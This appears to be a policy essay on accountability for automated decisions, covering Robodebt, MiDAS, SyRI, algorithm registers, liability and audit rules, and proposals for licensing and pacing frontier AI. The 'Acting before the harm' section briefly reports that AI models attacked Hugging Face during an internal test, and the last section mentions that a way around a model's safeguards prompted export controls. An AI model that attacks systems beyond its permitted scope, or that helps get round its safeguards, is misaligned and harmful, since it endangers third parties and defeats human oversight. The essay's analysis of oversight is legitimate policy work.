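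The two departments withheld or were slow to share further warnings. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says Social Services received advice from an outside law firm in August 2018 and didn't pass it on. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised Human Services that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied solely on averaging. Human Services took six weeks to tell Social Services about this advice.

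### Why letters and appeals didn't stop it

In its letters, the department typically mentioned a difference between two income figures and asked the recipient to confirm or update her details. It didn't explain that it had assumed she earned the same amount every fortnight. Even if the café worker figured that out, she had to find old payslips or bank statements, which could date back to the 2010–11 tax year. If the letter went to an old address, she might first hear about the debt from a collector.

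People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The Royal Commission counted at least 424 tribunal rulings against averaging, according to a minister's interview in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 rulings accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. On those figures, the department lost 79 per cent of these cases. But the rulings covered only about one in 800 of the people with Robodebts, and each decided a single case.

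On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five detailed rulings that the scheme was unlawful. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level. The department never appealed to the second level, where decisions were published, so other recipients and their lawyers had no public ruling to cite. Carney left the tribunal and made his argument publicly in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), where he pointed out that the government had never explained its legal reasoning. The manager of the department's appeals branch later told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read a key 2017 ruling, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

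The department could avoid a court ruling in a similar way. In 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the department dropped her debt, which left the judge nothing to decide. Deanna Amato sued next. The department recalculated her debt too and found she owed almost nothing, but she continued the case, partly to recover interest on the tax refund the department had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no valid basis. A class action began the same month, and the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

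### What Australia has paid

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest payments, gives these figures and records many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

The government refunded the money and in 2021 settled the class action for another $112 million. At the time, the claimants had little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. After a change of government, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, many of which the government had not handed over in the class action.

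They supported a new claim for *misfeasance in public office*. To win, the claimants would have had to prove that an official acted unlawfully, knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, and knew that people would probably be harmed or recklessly ignored the risk. They would also have had to show that the conduct caused their losses. The government settled again before any court decided whether an official had done this. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement and approved up to $548.5 million more:

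- $475 million for compensation, less $35 million for the company that funded part of the litigation
- up to $60 million to administer the payments
- $13.5 million for legal costs

The funder has since appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). About 125,000 people registered for compensation (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). If they received all the remaining money, they would get an average of about $3,500 each. People who repaid a false debt can get $1,750 without evidence, while those who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The judge expects the last of these payments by July 2028, 13 years after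 the scheme began.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure appears to include all $1.763 billion in debts, much of which the government never collected and had no right to. Excluding refunds, the two settlements total $660.5 million, or about $1,500 for each person with a Robodebt.

### What could have ended it sooner?

Publishing the averaging formula earlier would probably not have helped much, because critics had already shown by the end of 2016 how it produced false debts, and the scheme continued for almost three years. The legal advice was much more important. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to Cabinet with the proposal. With that advice, Cabinet might have dropped averaging, or it might have asked Parliament to make it lawful. If Parliament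 had agreed, the café worker could have owed $5,850 under a valid law, and her case in court would have been much weaker.

A letter saying "We assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight" would have helped her more, because it would have shown her the mistake immediately. With letters like that, more people would probably have disputed their debts. She would still have needed the payslips, and she might not have realised that the department had no right to demand them. More successful appeals might not have changed the scheme, since the department had already ignored hundreds. A public ruling in 2017 would have been harder to ignore, which is a good argument for the Royal Commission's proposal to publish first-level decisions that raise important legal questions.

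The effect of personal liability is harder to judge. The officials pay nothing under the 2026 settlement, and those who withheld advice might have acted differently if they had expected to pay for the consequences. But misfeasance depends on what an official knew, so fear of liability could also lead officials to avoid seeking legal advice or to leave it in draft. Departments did leave advice on Robodebt in draft, and the Royal Commission wanted them to finalise such drafts or record why they hadn't.

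The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks reforms to Cabinet proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman should prevent similar misconduct. There is less reason to think that paying for Robodebt has made Australian agencies careful about automation in general. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that officials suspended some automated penalties for jobseekers because of computer errors and failures to follow social security policy. In October 2026 the government confirmed it would resume the penalties, although advocates objected that it hadn't shown how it had fixed the problems.

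### Michigan's fraud machine

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The agency programmed it to find fraud if, for example, someone didn't return a questionnaire (Sixth Circuit, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). The agency then stopped the person's benefits, added penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Most people learned of the finding after the deadline to appeal (Sixth Circuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019). The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

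American law requires notice and a chance to reply before the state takes someone's property, so the claimants had a strong argument that Michigan had violated their rights. Getting paid was much harder. When they filed a class action in 2015, the state argued that they had sued too late and that it couldn't owe damages for breaking its own constitution. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but only for people whose money the state had first taken within six months of the lawsuit. In 2022 it ruled that the state can owe damages for such violations, except where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy (Cavanagh, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*).

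The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports about 3,000 claimants, so the average was roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. But the agency had wrongly accused almost 40,000 people, according to Gorchow (2021), in *Federal Windfall Not Jumpstarting Settlement Talks In Unemployment Case*. It had refunded money to many of the others, but they got no share of the settlement. The delay was also partly a choice, since Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct "egregious" while running for attorney general in 2018, then kept fighting the case after she won (Michigan Public, 2022).

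Other claimants sued officials personally in federal court. American officials have *qualified immunity*, which protects them unless they violated an already clearly established right. If a judge refuses immunity, the official can usually appeal before trial. In this case, a federal appeals court considered immunity in 2019 and was still considering it in 2023, eight years after the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone.

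### A Dutch court stops a system it couldn't check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits, and to flag people who might be committing fraud. It used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and the government refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, partly because fraudsters might learn to avoid them.

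In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But the state had to show that the intrusion was proportionate, and without access to the model the judges could not verify how it worked or whether it discriminated. The law also didn't require officials to tell people they had been flagged.

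The state's secrecy therefore hurt its own case in The Hague, because it had to justify a system that it wouldn't explain. The claimants didn't have to show that SyRI had made a mistake about anyone, or that anyone had lost money. The café worker, by contrast, had to disprove a calculation that nobody had explained to her.

The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. But the court had not banned risk scoring, and parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI". The ruling also did not help the tens of thousands of Dutch parents whom the tax authority had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, a separate scandal that brought down the government in 2021.

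### Public registers of algorithms

A court can examine a system only if somebody knows it exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard the next year. A record under the UK standard has a plain-language summary for the public and a longer section for experts (Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*). It covers who is responsible for the tool, why they use it, what data it needs, what part people play in the decision, and what risks the organisation has found.

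Central government departments, and public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public, must now record tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The exemptions broadly follow freedom-of-information law, so a department can withhold details that would endanger national security, help criminals or harm a supplier's commercial interests. These grounds are reasonable, but they make secrecy easiest to defend for systems that look for fraud or overpayments, as Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI all did.

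The register had six records after its pilots and 33 in January 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 by April 2026. By the end of 2025, the government had published records for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March, as it had promised. The promise didn't cover the public bodies attached to those departments, and the departments decided what to list. As with New York's hiring audits, outsiders can't tell how many records are missing, because they have no complete count of tools to compare with the 125. A National Audit Office survey in 2023 found 74 uses of AI in the 87 public bodies that replied, but AI has spread since then, and the register also covers simpler tools.

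Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had a similar duty to publish statements about how they use AI. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information.

No published study appears to show that a British record led anyone to change a system. Changes and discoveries have come in other ways. In 2020, after campaigners took it to court, the Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality. In 2024, a freedom-of-information request revealed an internal analysis showing that a welfare fraud model selected some groups too often, including people of certain ages and nationalities.

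The quickest change came in August 2020, when England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades for exams cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm lowered about 39 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. The regulator published its method on the day students got their results, and the government abandoned the grades four days later. Hundreds of thousands of families got their results on the same morning, and many could compare them with what teachers had expected. People with Robodebts received their letters separately over four years, and most had no reason to suspect that the same formula had produced other people's debts.

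Journalists and lawyers could at least use a register to learn which systems to ask about. Researchers could test this by counting the information requests, news reports and court challenges that rely on one of its records, and checking whether the department changed the tool afterwards.

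## Where do the three tools support one another, where do they conflict, and what lies beyond all three?

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau that produced the report, had compared only first and last names. The dealer told Ramirez the reason, so he knew he had something to contest. He used his legal right to ask for his file, but TransUnion's first reply left out the alert. He then sued on behalf of 8,185 people who could be identified from TransUnion's records as having similar alerts, and a jury awarded them about $60 million.

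Ramirez might never have asked for the file without the dealer's explanation, and he could have sued only for himself without the records. But in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the damages claims of 6,332 of the others, because TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to any business during the period in question. On that reasoning, if the van buyer finds the stranger's debt before she applies for a loan, she can have it corrected but probably can't get damages in a federal court.

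Records also have to last long enough to be useful. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Someone injured by a defective product normally has three years to sue. A hospital that deletes a drug pump's logs after seven months may have obeyed the AI Act and still left the patient without evidence, because a court can't make a company hand over records that no longer exist.

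Liability, in turn, makes disclosures more believable by making false ones expensive. Shen and colleagues point out that American consumers can't sue under federal law over a misleading food label, but competitors can. POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice maker, sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3 per cent pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, though a jury sided with Coca-Cola in 2016. AI developers have similar reasons to check their rivals' claims, and more expertise than most regulators. Investors may matter even more, because American shareholders can sue over false statements that affected a share price. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a misleading safety claim could cost it far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

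### When silence is cheaper

The same link between disclosure and lawsuits gives companies a reason to disclose less. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 books that it copied without permission. American copyright law generally sets minimum damages of $750 for each registered work, so losing a lawsuit over all of them would cost at least $7.5 million. Suppose also that an honest, detailed summary of the training data, of the kind California's AB 2013 is meant to produce, would raise the chance of losing such a lawsuit from 10 to 30 per cent:

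cost of disclosing = (30% − 10%) × $7.5 million = $1.5 million

cost of silence = $2,500 per violation

A developer saves money by staying silent unless a court counts more than 600 violations. The state would also have to bring the case, because private claimants can't collect the penalty. Shen and colleagues add that private claimants can get only a court order or their money back, which gives them more reason to sue under copyright or privacy law. The incentive to stay silent is strongest for developers with the most to hide, since the penalty doesn't increase with the number of books they copied.

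A vague summary is even safer, and probably satisfies the law. A better law, such as one that let a novelist look up her own book, would sharpen the conflict, because she could cite any match in a complaint.

Legislators could raise the penalty above $1.5 million, as the EU has done. They could also stop people from using a disclosure against the company that made it. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. That works well for near misses because nobody has lost anything. Protecting the developer in the same way would deprive the novelist of evidence, so I expect higher penalties to work better there. If the courts decide that training on copyrighted books is lawful, most of this conflict will disappear, but authors will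 also lose most of what they hoped to gain from disclosure.

### Can an audit become a defence?

Companies that accept safety standards often want protection from lawsuits in return. A *safe harbour* is a rule that gives this protection to a company that meets a set standard. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programmes follow a recognised framework.

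A regulator's approval sometimes has a similar effect. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled against Charles Riegel, who was injured when a balloon catheter burst during heart surgery. It did so because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter under its strictest procedure, and federal law barred most state claims over devices approved that way. A year later the Court let Diana Levine keep a $6.7 million award over a drug injection that led to the loss of her arm, although the agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had written a clause blocking state claims for devices but not for prescription drugs.

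How well a safe harbour protects people depends on what its standard requires. The company that makes software for drug pumps would pay $60,000 a year to test its updates on a simulated ward, and the tests would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. Suppose a $20,000 audit would protect the company from all claims. If the audit standard required the ward tests, the company would run them and pay $80,000 in total. Otherwise it would pay only for the audit, skip the tests and leave patients with $200,000 of expected harm. Supporters of safe harbours hope that competition among private auditors will keep improving the standards, but auditors could also compete by making their standards easier to meet.

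California considered this bargain and dropped it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves successive versions of the bill. An early one would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, but the presumption would probably have helped developers end cases before claimants saw the companies' internal records.

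The governor signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but its summary still describes a state commission that the legislature had removed. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with expertise in AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The pump company could therefore show a jury its audit, and the patient could respond that the auditor never tested an update in a hospital ward.

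A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. The state had a practical reason to start with the auditors, since business groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In September, the state did impose one compulsory audit, on operators of companion chatbots that children use, and the same act lets harmed children and their parents sue.

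SB 813 allows auditors to take payment from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. That condition may not be enough to keep audits honest. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants ordinarily chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but California could adopt all of them for AI.

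### The reviewer who takes the blame

Several laws encourage companies to put a person between an automated system and the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls one danger of this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose crew suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

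A later case fits the description fairly well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so there was some basis for blaming her. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the boredom of watching a machine that nearly always works.

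A loan officer can end up in a similar position. Suppose the bank gives her 240 of the system's recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. Comparing a debt record with an applicant's identity documents takes ten minutes, so she could properly check only 48 files. She approves the van buyer's refusal with the rest, and the bank can then tell a regulator that a trained person reviewed it. She may lose her job over the mistake, but she is unlikely to pay the damages, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness.

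Shifting blame can also weaken a developer's incentive to take care, as dividing damages among several companies does. If courts regularly assign most of the fault to the nurse who confirmed the dose, the ward tests may cost the pump company more than they save it in damages.

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. A bank could test its oversight by adding files with known errors to the loan officer's queue, much as airport scanners show security staff fake images of weapons. If she catches 3 errors out of 20, the regulator should treat the review as very little protection, though the fault would lie mainly with whoever gave her two minutes a file.

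### Five kinds of harm

The table compares what the tools can do for different kinds of harm.

| Harm | Which tool acts | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong decision | Explanation | A specific reason, the underlying record and someone who can change the result | The reason is vague, or the correction comes too late |
| Discrimination visible only in statistics | Disclosure to an auditor or regulator, then a discrimination claim | Results for each group | Data are missing, or the company decides the law doesn't cover it |
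| Small losses spread over millions | Liability, through a group claim or a regulator's lawsuit | A way to combine claims | Contracts forbid group claims, or nobody notices the loss |
| Injury from a product | Liability | Logs, test records and proof of cause | Evidence disappears, or the company can't pay |
| Catastrophe | Disclosure of risks, with liability for smaller accidents | Warning signs and someone with power to act on them | The first serious accident is also the worst |

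Detecting statistical discrimination depends on what companies must report. In The Regulatory Review, Talbert proposes that deployers tell regulators about any statistically significant gap between groups, but significance depends heavily on the number of people. The retailer whose tool passed 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women has a gap of ten percentage points, which falls just short of significance by the usual test. A bank that approves about half of a million applicants, split equally between men and women, would have to report even a gap of 0.3 points. A reporting rule would therefore also need a trigger based on the size of the gap, to cover cases like the retailer's.

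Liability can also fail when each person loses too little to sue over. Suppose a phone company's billing software overcharges five million customers by $8 each. The company gains $40 million, and no customer would pay a lawyer to recover $8. Judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A group claim could recover the money, but in 2011 the Supreme Court allowed companies to enforce contracts that require individual arbitration and rule out group claims. The case was about $30.22 in tax that AT&T had charged a couple on a phone it advertised as free.

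Lawyers have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, for which it owed about $9.5 million in filing fees. Mass filings are easier to organise when each claim is worth thousands of dollars than when it is worth $8. For the phone customers, a lawsuit by the state is more promising because their contracts don't bind a public agency. The agency must first learn about the overcharge, so a duty to report billing errors would help even if no customer read the reports.

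### Acting before the harm

Liability can't compensate the victims of a disaster that bankrupts the company, and a published risk assessment doesn't stop anyone from training the model. Competition makes these limits worse, and a Lawfare essay on tort law warns that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. Several AI executives therefore want governments to have stronger powers.

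Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises the details. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, begins to train a new model:

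1. It must assess the model's risks when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' check whether its safety practices work as it describes.
3. A government agency, or a tester that the government licenses, examines the model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks.
4. If the model is too capable for its safeguards, the government can block its release or stop the training.
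5. Northgate must wait before it uses the finished model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.

Parekh calls the power in the fourth step "something close to a license to train". Control over training matters because a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a power to block releases would have come too late. Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over limits on computing power, because these thresholds let a developer continue by improving its safeguards.

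These powers would not address most of the harms in the table. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential Anthropic draft would allow blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, thresholds similar to those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to Parekh, Amodei also says that complying shouldn't protect a company from liability, so the plan contains no safe harbour.

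Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes this to competitive pressure. If Northgate leads its nearest rival by 90 days and waits 75 days alone, it gives up most of its lead, but if the law makes both companies wait, neither gains on the other.

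An agency's power to block a release also depends on its ability to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a federal centre must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. If five developers each release six models a year and one team needs six weeks per model, the centre needs at least four teams. With two, it would miss nearly half of the models. If developers had to wait for the result, a slow agency would delay their releases, giving them a reason to lobby for its budget.

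In a June essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. That agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. It had earlier certified the plane while leaving much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had misled it about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. A licensing agency therefore still needs honest disclosure, and penalties large enough to make companies provide it.

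### Who would gain from these powers?

The main political objection is that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the large companies may want to protect their position and block competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of its own regulator. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the big companies don't need to capture anything, because they write the rules themselves.

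The concern is reasonable whatever the executives' motives are. If testing a model costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while one with $200 million spends 10 per cent. Privacy law is a cautionary example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

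Exempting small companies would reduce the burden, but a small company can build a dangerous model too. A threshold based on capability would cover that model and spare most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models. The government could also pay for the tests, perhaps with a levy on developers' revenue. If the large developers opposed that, their critics would have a stronger case.

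The American government has already used one of these powers without the process that Amodei wants, which is another reason to worry about who holds them. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reports that a way around the models' safeguards prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best. They argue that the Pentagon's separate actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional.

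Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. At a minimum, the agency would have to publish its thresholds, give the developer written reasons and let a court review them quickly. Some test results would have to stay secret, because describing how a model helps make a pathogen could be dangerous. A judge could read those results in private, but the public would have to trust the judge.
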